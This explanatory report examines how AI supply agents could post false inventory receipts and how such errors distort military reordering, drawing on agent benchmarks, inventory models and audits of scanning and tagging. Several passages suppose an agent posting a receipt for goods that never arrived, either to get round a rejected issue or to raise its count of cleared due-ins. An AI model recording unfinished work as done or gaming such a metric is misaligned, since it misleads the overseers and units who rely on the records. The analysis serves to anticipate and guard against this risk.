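Shi and colleagues did not measure how common the failures in these cases are. AutoVend also does not establish that newer models understand delivery dates better, because its morning report summarizes what is in transit, while the Vending-Bench agents had to work that out from their emails.

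### Whether a real ledger would reject the entry

The AutoVend simulator could reject the 49 allocations because its warehouse exists only as numbers in the program, so its stock record always matches its stock. The simulator checks each item in a request, makes the transfers that are possible and returns a reason for each one it rejects.

A military stock system can check an entry only against other entries. If an agent tries to issue a fuel pump when the record shows none, a system that checks issues against the recorded balance will reject the entry, much as the simulator did. But if the record wrongly shows one pump, the system will accept the issue, and nobody will discover the error until a worker finds the shelf empty. The depot then sends a materiel release denial.

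Receipts are harder to check than issues because they add to the balance instead of drawing on it. The system can compare a receipt with the due-in, which can catch an agent that invents an order or picks the wrong one. But this check will not catch an agent that picks the right order and is wrong about whether the item arrived. A false receipt for the missing fuel pump would match the document number, the item and the quantity, because the company did order one pump under that number.

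Suppose an agent has the job of issuing the pump to the mechanic and can also post receipts:

1. The agent tries to issue the pump, and the system rejects the entry because the balance is zero.
2. It finds the open due-in and sees that the expected date has passed.
3. It posts a receipt, and the balance rises to one.
4. It tries the issue again, and the system accepts it.

The entries now all agree, but the truck still has no pump. The rejection in the first step made matters worse, because it gave the agent a reason to post the receipt. This sequence is hypothetical. The Vending-Bench and AutoVend agents could not have followed it, because neither simulator gave them a tool for posting receipts. When they were wrong about an arrival, the stock record stayed correct and the next attempt to move the goods exposed the mistake.

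### Lost orders and correct diagnoses

An agent that handles orders also has to notice when an order will not arrive. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested this and other ordering problems in 1,320 simulated cases, 600 of which use real demand data. The agent has an anticipated delivery time, and in each period it sees the stock on hand, past demand and the earlier orders that have arrived, then decides how much to order. In some cases orders arrive at once or after a fixed delay. In others the delay varies and some orders never arrive.

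The simulator works out the next period's stock as follows:

*I*(*t*+1) = max(0, *I*(*t*) + *A*(*t*) − *d*(*t*))

Here *I* is the stock on hand, *A* is the quantity that arrives and *d* is demand. *A* never includes lost orders, so the agent can see that the goods have not arrived, but it is not told whether they are late or lost.

Conventional ordering formulas are poor at spotting lost orders. A typical formula orders enough to bring the stock on hand plus the goods on the way up to a target, so a lost order can keep counting as goods on the way. Baek and colleagues found that language models were better at spotting lost orders and did well when delivery times varied. The formula they tested did better when delivery times were long but fixed, because the models could lose track of orders still on the way. The models also sometimes mistook random variation in demand for a real change.

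Results were best when the formula made a recommendation and the model made the final decision. With Gemini 3 Flash, this combination scored 0.538 on a normalized measure of profit, compared with 0.445 for the formula alone and 0.494 for the model alone.

In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, people who made the final decision after seeing the model's recommendation and reasoning scored 0.534, while the same system without a person scored 0.482. They could step in when the model's reasoning was wrong, for example when it missed a lost order. People who could only give the model occasional guidance scored 0.464, so the benefit depended on making the final decision.

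Both the people and the models worked from an accurate list of arrivals. A false receipt would mark the lost order as delivered, so the list would no longer show that it was missing.

Agents can still place bad orders when their records are accurate. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had agents manage supplies for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. The agents had accurate figures for stock, goods in transit and demand, but they had to infer six underlying conditions, including port congestion, a supplier's health and the state of the Suez Canal, from weekly signs. Before each order, an agent had to write down what it thought was happening, which let Deb and Krishnan judge its diagnosis separately from its decision.

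The agents' options included sea freight, which cost $4 per unit and took three weeks, and air freight, which cost $15 per unit and arrived the following week. Each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

Deb and Krishnan scored the total cost of each run against two benchmarks. A score of 0 means the run cost the same as a simple rule that orders up to a fixed target regardless of any sign of trouble. A score of 1 means it cost the same as a statistical program that received the same weekly information as the agents, plus the true probabilities built into the simulation. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each played the same 50 scenarios.

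All four models identified 84 to 88 percent of the hidden problems, typically within a week of their start, but their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Two models did worse than the rule that ignored the signs, although they had identified the problems slightly faster than the other two.

Some of the losses came from doing too little. In scenarios with long-lasting trouble, 34 to 43 percent of the bad weeks that a model had diagnosed correctly still ended with the stock running out, partly because the weeks bad enough to notice were also the hardest to get through. One tempting mistake in these scenarios was to stop ordering until a congested port cleared. Goods ordered during the congestion would have arrived as it cleared, so waiting only prolonged the shortage.

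The two lowest-scoring models ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, but they appear to have spent more on preventing shortages than it was worth.

AutoVend agents also failed to act on accurate information. In a second Kimi K3 run, the agent bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month. One product had recorded no sales in that period and the warehouse already held 2,158 units of it, but the agent ordered 80 more. Claude Sonnet 5.5's machines were empty on about a quarter of site-days, although the warehouse held products to fill them. Preventing false receipts would therefore not be enough to make an ordering agent reliable.

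### Three routes to a false receipt

An AI agent with permission to post receipts could post a false one because it treats a planned delivery as completed, because it treats a shipper's message as confirmation that the goods arrived, or because its managers count closed items. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

The best-supported error is treating an expected arrival as one that has happened. Suppose the company's due-in for the fuel pump gives April 10 as the expected date. An agent making this mistake would post the receipt that morning, while the pallet sat in the wrong lane at the distribution point. Vending-Bench reports the misreading in models from several developers. The false receipt is an inference, because those agents had no way to post one. We also don't know how often current models would make the mistake, because AutoVend's account of failures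 contains no clear example.

An agent that mistakes a shipper's message for an arrival could post a false receipt much earlier. The depot sent its shipment status for the pump on March 4, and an agent that took "shipped" to mean "complete" could post a receipt the same day. An agent could also overlook the Navy code that distinguishes goods at a processing center from goods on the ship. A carrier's proof of delivery may be genuine but refer to a distribution point, and an agent could read it as delivery to the unit. These examples are mainly an inference from how the messages work. Agents in Vending-Bench made a similar mistake, but they relied on a date in a confirmation email, not on a notice that the goods had left.

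An agent that has interpreted the records correctly can still close items falsely if it is judged by how many it closes. Suppose a supply office judges an agent by how many overdue due-ins it clears. To clear one for a missing pump, the agent could get someone to find the pump, which may take several telephone calls and a search of a yard. It could also post a receipt without finding the pump, which takes one entry and reduces the overdue count by the same amount. An office that measures only that count would mistake the false entry for faster work.

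Skelton reports the records that the DLA Weapons Support bots completed and the hours they saved, but not how many records were correct. This is not evidence that the bots made false entries, since a script follows its rule whether or not anybody counts the results. The risk of false entries is greater with an agent that can choose how to meet its target.

None of the four experiments could have shown an agent taking this route, because they scored agents on profit, cost or net worth instead of closed records. In AutoVend, goods in transit counted toward the final score at the same value as goods in the warehouse, so an agent gained nothing by claiming that an order had arrived. The experiments also did not measure how often agents report unfinished work as done, so the argument that agents would take this route rests on their incentive to do so.

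In STOCKTAKE, agents often wrote down a correct diagnosis and then placed a poor order. So a note in an agent's log that the pump is still missing is only weak evidence that the agent will leave the due-in open.

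## What a false receipt does to later orders

A false receipt usually does most of its harm after the day it is posted, because supply systems use the recorded stock to decide when to order more.

### Inventory position and the reorder point

If a supply system counted only the stock on the shelf, it would keep placing new orders until the first one arrived. To avoid this, it also counts goods that are on their way. The Department of Defense's *DoD Supply Chain Materiel Management Procedures* (2018) gives the calculation:

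inventory position = stock on hand + stock due in − stock due out

Stock due out is what the unit owes customers whose requests it has recorded but not yet filled. The reorder point is the inventory position at which the unit should order again. Under the manual, the reorder point for an ordinary consumable item held by a unit is the expected use during the delivery time plus a safety level, which is extra stock in case a delivery is late or demand is unusually high. The unit then orders enough to bring the position back up to a set maximum.

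All three quantities come from records, so the calculation can run without anyone looking at the shelf. Posting a receipt moves goods from "due in" to "on hand" and leaves the total unchanged, so a check of the inventory position alone will not detect a false receipt posted by an agent.

### Sixty filters that never arrived

Suppose a maintenance company uses 2 fuel filters a day and deliveries take 15 days. It expects to use 30 filters while it waits and keeps a safety level of 10, so its reorder point is 40. On day 0 it has 40 filters and orders 60 more. The carrier loses the shipment, but on day 15, the expected delivery date, an AI agent posts a receipt for it.

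The record now shows 70 filters, but the shelf holds 10. Mechanics take the last one on day 20, when the record still shows 60. What happens next depends on how the clerk handles the next request for a filter.

If the clerk sends the mechanic away and records nothing, the recorded stock stays at 60 filters. It can't fall any further because the shelf is empty and there are none left to issue. Since 60 is above the reorder point, the system never orders another filter.

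If the clerk records each unmet request as stock due out, the inventory position keeps falling by 2 a day:

| Day | On the shelf | Recorded on hand | Due in | Due out | Inventory position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, after ordering | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| 15, before the false receipt | 10 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 70 |
| 15, after the false receipt | 10 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 20 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
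| 30, before reordering | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 30, after reordering | 0 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| 45, after delivery | 10 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The system reorders on day 30 and the filters arrive on day 45, after 25 days without any. Fifty of the 60 go to mechanics who have been waiting, leaving 10 on the shelf. The record shows 70, as it did on day 15, because it still counts the lost filters. Unless somebody corrects the balance, the shelf will be empty again on day 50, and the company will spend 25 days of every 30 without filters.

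A clerk could also enter each unmet request as if the mechanic had received the filter. The reorder would still come on day 30, and the false stock would shrink by 2 a day. But the record would show mechanics receiving filters they never got.

In practice, a clerk who finds an empty shelf on day 20 may correct the balance at once. From that day, the records also contain an obvious contradiction, since they show 60 filters on hand and a list of people waiting for filters. The risk is greater when the person or program that places orders never visits the shelf and nobody compares the balance with the waiting list.

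### An honest due-in can also block an order

If nobody posts the false receipt, the record on day 15 shows 10 filters on hand and 60 due in, so the inventory position is still 70. On day 20 the position is 60. The system doesn't reorder on either day, just as it didn't after the false receipt.

This time the record shows no filters on hand and an order five days late, so a clerk has a reason to call the supplier. If the clerk confirms the loss on day 20 and clears the due-in, the position drops to zero and the system orders 100 filters, the company's maximum. They arrive on day 35, so the company goes 15 days without filters instead of 25. If the clerk had confirmed the loss on day 15, the gap would have been 10 days.

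Simple ordering formulas don't include that judgment. In Baek and colleagues' simulations with varying delivery times, each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The formula scored 0.154 on profit in these simulations, compared with 0.353 for Gemini 3 Flash alone and 0.385 for Gemini 3 Flash given the formula's recommendation.

An Army brigade had this problem with parts orders in GCSS-Army, the Army's supply and maintenance record system. *Using GCSS-Army to Address the Challenge of Long Lead Time Parts* (Shockley, 2020) describes the experience of an officer who oversaw the brigade's supply and maintenance support. Some orders had estimated ship dates of 2025 or 2027, and the units that had placed them found that the system had tied the orders to old document numbers, for example from 2015 or 2017.

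Other orders sat for weeks at the brigade's supply warehouse, even though a report showed the parts in stock there. The warehouse team found that many of these orders were stuck behind overdue due-ins (records of expected deliveries) for the same parts. Some were years old and came from the Army's previous record systems. GCSS-Army was holding the new orders to match them to the old deliveries. Shockley writes that the vast majority of these deliveries would never arrive, or probably had arrived without anyone closing the record. The team gradually cleared the old records with help from another brigade, and estimated ship dates improved.

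The brigade also had "phantom parts", which the system counted as available although mechanics had installed them months or years earlier. Nobody had closed the old faults the parts were issued for. When a vehicle broke down and needed the same part, the system treated the phantom part as available and lowered the priority of the new order. These parts did not appear on the unit's own stock list, so a clerk checking that list would have found nothing wrong. The brigade's usual report listed only faults that put equipment out of action and ran to 30 to 35 pages, while a report with every recorded fault ran to over 300.

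Shockley does not say how many dead due-ins or phantom parts there were, and some of the long waits had other causes, such as rarely used parts that the Army had to buy under a new contract. The account is still good evidence that old entries can delay new orders, because clearing the entries improved the dates.

GCSS-Army already had a tool for finding these entries, an "overdue delivery" function that lets managers reconcile late deliveries every day (Talleyrand, 2012, *GCSS–Army Materiel Management*). The brigade's due-ins had grown old anyway, presumably because nobody was working through the list. An order falsely marked as received would never appear on that list, because the receipt closes the due-in. Talleyrand also says that the system does not automatically reorder items that nobody has consumed. That rule prevents waste, but a unit that never got the item and has none on the shelf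 cannot consume it, so the system would not automatically reorder it.

### Arrivals that nobody recorded

A missed receipt has the opposite effect and tends to produce duplicate orders, as it did in both Iraq campaigns. Suppose the 60 filters arrive on day 15, but nobody posts them. The shelf holds 70, while the record shows 10 on hand and 60 due in. The recorded inventory position is still correct at 70, so the system does not order early.

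By day 20 the record shows no filters on hand and an overdue due-in. A clerk who doesn't check the shelf may conclude that the shipment is lost and clear the due-in. The system then orders 100 more filters. With the 60 on the shelf, the company now has 160 in stock or on order, against a maximum of 100.

An overdue due-in is therefore only a reason to investigate. An agent that automatically clears every late due-in will reorder goods that have already arrived, while one that posts a receipt for every late due-in will leave units without goods that have not arrived. To choose the right entry, the agent needs to know where the filters are, and neither the expected date nor the inventory position shows that.

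### How often stock records are wrong

The largest studies of stock records come from shops, where researchers can compare thousands of records with what staff count on the shelves. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65 percent were wrong. The average error was five units per item, according to a later summary in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025). Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variation in errors, and differences between product categories for 26.4 percent. Most of the variation was therefore between items of the same kind in the same store, so a store's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular record.

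In *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, Kang and Gershwin (2004) simulated a store's stock of one product for a year to study what happens when goods disappear without anyone recording the loss. Customers wanted about 10 units a day, deliveries took three days, and the store ordered 50 units whenever its inventory position fell to 41 or below. With no losses, the store failed to meet 0.5 percent of demand.

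When theft and other unrecorded losses averaged 1 percent of demand, 17 percent of demand went unmet. When they averaged 2.4 percent, more than half went unmet. Each loss added to the stock that existed only in the record, until that false stock alone kept the record above the reorder point. Kang and Gershwin call this "freezing". The same thing happened to the filters when the clerk recorded nothing. Their store's record froze after many small losses, while one false receipt froze the maintenance company's record in a day. The model assumes that nobody corrects the record during the year, so its figures show how bad neglect can get and are not estimates for a typical shop.

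Short delivery times made freezing worse. With instant delivery, losses of 1 percent left about three-quarters of demand unmet. A store that can restock quickly sets a low reorder point, so less false stock is needed to keep the recorded stock above that point. If the filters took 30 days to arrive instead of 15, the company's reorder point would be 70, and 60 false filters could not stop it from reordering. The company would still be without filters for 25 days, because the lost shipment was 30 days' supply and the safety level covers only five days.

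To test the effect of wrong records in real stores, Rekik and colleagues worked with a British grocery chain and compared records with stock counts in 11 stores, covering about 24,000 products. About 35 percent of the records were correct. Another 39 percent showed more stock than the store had, and 25 percent showed less.

Rekik and colleagues then compared two similar city-centre stores. Both had done a full count about six months earlier, and one counted again. Over the next two months, sales fell at both stores, but less at the one that had recounted. The researchers put the benefit of the count at about 11 percent of sales. All of it came from products whose records had shown too much stock. Products with correct records, or with more stock than recorded, showed no clear gain, which suggests that tidying the shelves was not the cause. This pattern would be expected if stock that existed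 only in the records had been blocking orders. But with only one pair of stores, some other difference between them could have affected the size of the result.

### How far this applies to military stocks

The 65 percent figure is not a sound estimate for military records. Shoppers steal and misplace goods, so Rekik and colleagues expect warehouses, which have no customers, to show a different pattern of errors. Most retail errors are also small. In the British stores, 90 percent of records were within 10 units of the count, but a false receipt can add a whole shipment at once.

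Inventory records contain errors even where there are no shoppers. Supply Chain Management Review's *Inventory accuracy essential but often overlooked* describes a large electronics retailer where 25 percent of a new store's records were wrong before it opened. The likely source was the warehouse that supplied it. Rekik and colleagues also cite a 1960 study of a US government supply facility, which traced about 80 percent of discrepancies to the procedures for correcting them.

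Evidence from the armed forces is patchy. GAO traced a sample of Air Force equipment held by contractors at five sites and recorded in three systems. It verified all 187 sampled records in two of the systems, but could not find about a third of the sampled items in the other. It could not locate 18 of 96 items at a site in Florida and 58 of 104 at one in Texas. The third system had no serial numbers, so when a contractor returned one of several identical items, the Air Force could not tell which record to update.

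The sample consisted of equipment such as heaters and test instruments, which units do not use up and reorder as they do filters. Still, the contrast between the systems suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how each system is designed and run. GAO reports that in fiscal year 2024 auditors found inconsistent controls for the Army account that includes spare parts and ammunition. This finding is a reason for caution, but it does not show how many of the Army's balances were wrong.

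The reordering arithmetic applies to military supply better than the error rates do, since the DoD manual uses the same kind of reorder point as Kang and Gershwin's model. But a shopper who finds an empty shelf usually leaves no record, while a mechanic may file a formal request, which lowers the inventory position and eventually triggers an order. A mechanic who instead takes the part from a broken vehicle, as Marines did in 2003, may not file a request.

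A lack of demand is also harder to interpret in a military unit than in a store. Sales were so frequent in Kang and Gershwin's simulated store that a day without any almost certainly meant an empty shelf. A military unit may not need a particular gearbox for months, so it can go a long time without noticing that the gearbox on its record does not exist.

### How one false balance spreads

Under the Department of Defense manual, units also supply their stock data to the managers who decide what to buy, repair or move between units. Commands in the theater use the data to plan operations and redirect goods, and the services use it to judge whether their weapon systems are ready.

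The false receipt for 60 filters could mislead all of them. On day 25, a planner loading a convoy sees 60 filters listed at the company and leaves filters off the convoy. A manager might instead tell the company to give 30 of them to a neighboring unit. If that unit cancels its own order because it expects the 30, both units will run short. Trucks that need filters are still out of action, but a readiness report based on the stock record could list them as waiting for mechanics instead of parts. A commander might then send more mechanics.

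In the United States, a manager who includes unit stocks when deciding how much to buy will count the same 60 filters and may buy too few. The manager is unlikely to spot the error in a worldwide total, particularly when other information about demand is poor. ExecutiveGov's *DOD IG Report Calls for In-Depth Review of Military Services’ Spare Parts* describes an audit of the forecasts that the Army sends the Defense Logistics Agency for Army repair depots. The forecasts were only 20 percent accurate in fiscal year 2021. The Army overstated its needs by more than $200 million and ordered $148 million of parts it had not forecast.

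Poor knowledge of stocks can cause surpluses and shortages at the same time. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the Army had not verified whether it had adequate spare parts for the M88, an armored vehicle that recovers disabled tanks. The Army was keeping parts it might not need, while potential shortages of other parts affected how many M88s were ready for use. The office did not attribute this to false receipts.

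A false receipt can also distort the figures used to set future reorder points. If nobody records unmet requests, the company's recorded use of filters falls to zero after day 20. Suppose it recalculates its reorder point on day 60 from the previous 60 days of records. It issued 40 filters in that time, or two-thirds of a filter a day, so its expected use over a 15-day delivery falls from 30 to 10. With the same safety level, the reorder point drops from 40 to 20, although the trucks need as many filters as before.

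The delivery history is wrong as well. Because the agent posted the receipt on the expected date, the lost shipment appears as a delivery that took exactly 15 days. If the agent does this with every late order, deliveries will always seem to be on time, and the company will have no reason to hold more safety stock. Correcting the filter balance to zero would get the next order started but leave both histories wrong.

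## Choosing the physical evidence that goods have arrived

The agent posted a receipt for the 60 lost filters based only on a date. Physical confirmation is evidence that comes from contact with the goods, such as a scan, a sensor reading, a count or an inspection. Each proves something narrower than "the filters arrived". A scan shows that a label was in front of a scanner, and a tracker shows where the tracker is, but neither proves that the right goods were attached.

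### Barcode scans

A barcode is a number printed as a pattern of bars or squares. A scanner reads the pattern, and software looks up the number and records it with the time and usually the user's name. The label costs almost nothing, so most of the expense is the scanner and the worker's time. The scan proves that someone pointed a scanner at that label or a copy of it. It shows where only if the scanner also records its position.

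US staff have used handheld scanners to check the serial numbers of sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine, such as Javelin missiles. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD Should Analyze the Use of Barcode Scanners for Conducting Inventories* (2024) reports that 11 of the 13 interviewed offices that handle US military aid abroad thought scanners could make these inventories more efficient. But in scanner records from December 2022 to February 2024, the inspectors found at least 12 cases in which a single scan filled in ten serial numbers. If those ten weapons had since been separated, the scan would have recorded nine of them as present without anyone checking them. A software update in January 2024 improved the scanners.

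Barcodes on older night-vision devices were often worn or missing. The scanners worked badly in cold and rain, so staff stood outside typing in serial numbers by hand. At one Ukrainian site, which did not allow scanners inside, half of the monitored weapons had come back from the front damaged or malfunctioning. The serial numbers on their containers did not match the weapons inside, so even an accurate scan of a container would have recorded the wrong number for the weapon.

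Typed numbers are especially weak evidence when an AI agent can write to the system, because the agent can copy a matching document number from the due-in. A number counts as physical confirmation only if it came from a scanner, so the system has to record which device entered the number as well as the number itself.

### Parcels scanned before they were delivered

The best figures on scans made in the wrong place come from the US Postal Service. Its carriers are supposed to scan each parcel at the customer's address to record that they delivered it or tried to. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Package Delivery Scanning* (2017) examined the second half of 2016, when carriers scanned more than 2 billion parcels. The auditors selected 25.5 million scans made between 7 p.m. and the carrier's departure the next morning and checked them against location data.

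| Location of the scan | Number of scans |
|---|---|
| Away from the carrier's post office | 15.3 million |
| At the post office | 1.9 million |
| Unknown | 8.3 million |

The 1.9 million improper scans were about 0.1 percent of the total. If the scans with no location were also improper, the share would be about 0.5 percent. Both figures are incomplete error rates because the auditors left out the hours when carriers were on the street. GAO's *U.S. Postal Service* (2018) notes that almost all parcels are scanned accurately, according to Postal Service data. The carrier may still have delivered an improperly scanned parcel the next day.

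Of the late-night and early-morning scans with a known location, 11 percent came from the post office. The time of a scan is therefore a useful warning sign, even when scans overall are very reliable.

Some staff made these scans to clear an end-of-day report that listed parcels without a final scan. When carriers brought parcels back undelivered, staff sometimes entered a code such as "Blocked Receptacle", which cleared them from the report. Staff also did not always have a procedure for scanning many parcels going to one address. At one post office, 58 percent of the 4,088 scans made indoors were for a single customer who received many parcels. An agent judged by its number of overdue due-ins would have a similar reason to make false entries.

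The auditors used location data to identify the improper scans, but 8.3 million scans had no location, including 6 million from older devices that could not record one. The auditors also had difficulty establishing who had made another 105 million scans. They recommended that the scanner display a warning when a carrier tries to record a delivery from inside the post office.

The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Field Operations Service Review* (2025) found fewer improper scans at 58 of 72 previously audited delivery offices, but they remained a problem at other offices around the country.

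### Passive and active radio tags

A radio tag sends a number to a reader, so nobody has to point a scanner at it. A passive tag draws its power from the reader's signal instead of a battery, which makes it cheap enough to put on a single carton but limits its range. According to Packaging Digest's *RFID for the Department of Defense*, the DoD's standard required tags to be readable from up to 3 meters away while a forklift carried the pallet through a doorway at up to 10 miles an hour. This is a requirement for the tags, not a measured success rate in working warehouses. Metal and liquids can block the signal.

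An active tag has its own battery, and shippers usually attach it to a container or a large pallet. A reader at a gate wakes any tag within about 300 feet, according to RFID Journal's *Savi-DoD Contract Brings Cellular Connectivity, Mobility to Asset Management*. The tag then sends an ID number, which software matches to a shipment. Route Fifty's 2003 article *Tag Team* lists the price of a tag as $99, down from $149, and the range of a handheld reader as about 100 feet.

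Readers cost far more than tags. Snyder and Guilliams (1995), in *Integration of Automatic Identification Technology into MTMC Operations*, estimated a cost of about $50,000 for a portable set with one fixed reader, four handheld readers, a laptop, software and a satellite terminal.

A read proves that the tag was near the reader. For an active tag, that can mean anywhere within 300 feet, an area of about six and a half acres. In the fuel pump example, the yard crew put the pallet in the wrong lane, but a reader at the distribution point could have read its tag from either lane. It could also have read a tag on a truck that was only driving past.

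How the shipper wrote the tag determines what a read reveals about the contents. The Department of Defense's *Active Radio Frequency Identification (RFID) In-Transit Visibility (ITV) Data Requirements* (2011) describes "data-rich" tags, which carry the shipment details themselves, and "license plate" tags, which carry only a number that points to details on a central server. A clerk who can't reach the server learns from a license plate tag only that a tagged box is nearby. The read leads to no shipment if the shipper never wrote the tag, and to an old shipment if the shipper reused the tag without updating it.

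Even a properly written tag can repeat a mistake in the paperwork. Snyder and Guilliams found that about 40 percent of DoD shipments in commercial containers had missing or inaccurate documents, and concluded that these problems tended to undermine every plan for using tags. The figure is three decades old and should not be used as a current rate, but a tag still gets its list of contents from the shipper's data, so scanning it can't correct a list that was wrong at the depot.

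Tags can also fail in transit. If the battery dies, the reads stop and the receipt is missed, even if the cargo arrives safely. If someone moves the cargo to another container and leaves the tag behind, the reads continue and lead to a false receipt.

The tags also need working readers and a working network. Ann Scotti, who managed the Army's tagging office in 2003, told Route Fifty, "If we have stable power and communications, it works fine." Officials estimated that most pallets and containers in the campaign had no tags, although shortly before the invasion the tag manufacturer's president had said in Nextgov's *DOD builds high-tech supply chain* that the tags had made military logistics "as predictable as FedEx logistics".

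### What the tagging rules now require

The DoD no longer requires its suppliers to use passive tags. It introduced the requirement in 2005 for certain goods going to two depots, and extended it to many more sites in 2011. Compliance was uneven at first. Defense One's *DOD RFID efforts converge* (2008) reports an Inspector General's finding that about 10 percent of new supply contracts still did not meet the requirement.

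The DoD dropped the rule in October 2022, citing unnamed "more cost-effective technologies" (Federal Register, 2022). The suppliers' paperwork was probably not the main expense. They sent about 19.7 million electronic notices a year to link tags to shipments, but the DoD estimated that each took just over a second.

RFID Journal's *DOD Releases Final RFID Policy* describes a 2004 policy that required an active tag on every container leaving the continental United States, with the contents written to the tag at the point of origin. In a 2019 manual, the Department of Defense tells the forces to use barcodes, tags or similar technology in all logistics processes wherever possible. They must equip ports according to cargo volume and forward data from their own tracking devices to a server that the Army maintains. The manual also sets standards for passive tags, but it predates the 2022 change,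 so warehouse staff cannot rely on it as evidence that suppliers still have to attach them.

The DoD plans to phase out active tags in favor of trackers that report by satellite or cellular network, according to RFID Journal's *U.S. Department of Defense Signs New Contract for Supply Chain Visibility*. It has bought both types. An Army release by Pham describes a contract worth up to $45 million for active tags and readers. Geoforce's *Next Generation Transponder-II (NGT-II) In-Transit Visibility ID/IQ Contract* describes one worth up to $72.8 million for satellite and cellular trackers, running to September 2030. These figures are limits on total spending, so they don't show what one device costs.

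During the changeover, some shipments will have a tag, some a tracker and some neither. An agent that assumes goods haven't arrived unless a tag has been read would miss the arrival of any shipment that never had a tag.

### Satellite and cellular trackers

A satellite tracker calculates its position from navigation satellites and sends it over a satellite or cellular network. It doesn't need a reader installed at a gate, so it can report from a road or an improvised yard.

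Each report shows where the tracker was at a certain time. To save its battery, a tracker may report only a few times a day. If it reports every 12 hours and its last reported position is the distribution point, the container could have left 11 hours ago. An agent that reads the position without the time might say that the container is still there, or treat a brief stop as a delivery.

Trackers share some of the weaknesses of tags. The battery can die, and someone can remove the tracker or leave it on an empty container. A steel roof or a stack of containers can block the signal, and jamming can stop the tracker from finding its position. Even an accurate position inside the company's compound does not show that the container still holds a fuel pump.

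### Seals, door sensors and scales

A numbered seal that is intact on arrival suggests that nobody has opened the container door since the shipper closed it. An electronic door sensor can add the time of any opening. Neither shows what the shipper put inside, so the seal can still be intact if the depot packed gaskets instead of filters. A broken seal calls for a check of the contents, but it does not prove theft, because customs officers also open containers.

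Scales are better at checking quantity, provided the goods are identical and the scale is precise enough. If each filter weighs half a kilogram, the full order of 60 weighs 30 kilograms, and a bench scale accurate to 100 grams would reveal a single missing filter. A truck scale that reads to the nearest 20 kilograms might not show that ten were missing. Weighing cannot distinguish the right filters from wrong ones of the same weight.

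A weight sensor under a shelf is useful because it keeps measuring after delivery. If the record shows 60 more filters but the shelf gets no heavier, the receipt is suspect, although the filters could be in a crate on the floor beside the shelf.

### Photographs

A photograph can show a damaged box, a label or goods standing at a particular door. It is cheap, because most workers already carry a camera. It used to be fairly hard to fake, but with image generators it no longer is.

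Forging a delivery photo now takes little effort. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) describes a driver in Austin, Texas, who accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered, and sent an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's front door. The customer, Byrne Hobart, posted the picture beside a photograph of the real door, which looked nothing like the one in the picture. DoorDash investigated and permanently banned the driver.

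ARY News' *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (2026) reports that Hobart acknowledged such a story would be easy to fake, but that another Austin customer described the same experience with a driver who had the same display name. It is less clear how the picture got into the app. The Daily Dot describes an argument over whether drivers can upload stored images or must take live ones. Requiring live photographs would make forgery harder, but a driver could still point the camera at a picture on a screen.

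Hobart caught the forgery because he could compare the picture with his own door. A stock manager in the United States can't do that with a picture of a crate in Kuwait. The system could prompt the clerk to write a new code on the crate before photographing it. This would prevent the reuse of old pictures, but a forger could still add the code to a generated one. Photographs are therefore stronger evidence when they come directly from a known device, with a time and location, and when someone at the site occasionally checks the goods they show.

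Deliveries can be faked without forged images. Fortune's *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025) reports that a former driver pleaded guilty in a scheme that got DoorDash to pay for deliveries that never happened.

### Signatures

A genuine signature shows that a named person accepted responsibility for something. How much they checked before signing depends on the procedure. At a busy dock, a clerk may sign for "one pallet" without knowing what is on it.

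The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Accountability of Presidential Drawdown Authority Defense Item Deliveries* (November 2024) describes a more careful procedure at a logistics hub in Poland that sends US equipment to Ukraine. American staff compare the type and quantity of the goods with the shipping list. For goods in a container, staff check the container's number and seal, and verify the contents if the seal is broken. An American and a Ukrainian official then sign a form listing the transferred goods, and staff upload a copy. When a container's seal is intact, both signatures still rely partly on the shipper's list.

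The inspectors judged the hub's tracking effective, but the central database that the DoD used to report deliveries was much less accurate. They compared 162 lines of equipment marked as delivered in the database with the hub's records, and only 65 (40 percent) matched. According to the hub's records, the other 97 were still undelivered or only partly delivered on the date the database showed them as delivered.

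The main cause was that the services meant different things by "delivered":

| Service | When it counted equipment as delivered |
|---|---|
| Army | When the equipment left its starting point |
| Navy | When it reached the port in Europe |
| Marine Corps | A few days after it had confirmed arrival at the port in Europe |
| Air Force | No standard rule, but usually after confirmation from the Joint Staff's tracking or the hub |

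The Army's rule treated goods as having arrived once they were shipped, and an AI agent might do the same. The database could have been corrected using the signed forms, but nobody had ordered the hub's command to share them with the services. The services also had a financial reason to record deliveries early, because the DoD would pay to replace only equipment that the database listed as delivered. The inspectors warned that the services might ask for this money too soon, but did not say that anyone had made false entries to get it.

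The 40 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for all the aid sent to Ukraine, because the sample was not random. Some of it came from lists of deliveries that were still outstanding, where mismatches were more likely.

### Opening the box and counting

Opening the box and counting gives the strongest ordinary evidence of what arrived and how much, but it is also the slowest method. The US Army did this in Kuwait in 2004 to find out which containers it had and what was in them. Stars and Stripes, the US military newspaper, reports that 14 teams totaling 90 people went through every camp in the country, opened each container, verified and recorded the contents, and attached a gold tag to show that it had been counted.

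By the time of the report, the teams had counted 17,457 containers. About 1,000 were overdue rentals, and the Army expected to save about $6 million a year by returning them. They also found about three dozen containers that units passing through had lost. One held parts for a rocket launcher, and another held empty ammunition boxes worth $250,000.

DoD rules already required an electronic tag on every container shipped to the region and a scan whenever the container entered or left a storage yard. According to Stars and Stripes, troops had mislaid some containers in the confusion of the advance on Baghdad, and insurgent attacks on convoys had destroyed others. Either way, the last scan would place the container at the last yard it had passed through. Stars and Stripes did not report whether the three dozen lost containers had working tags.

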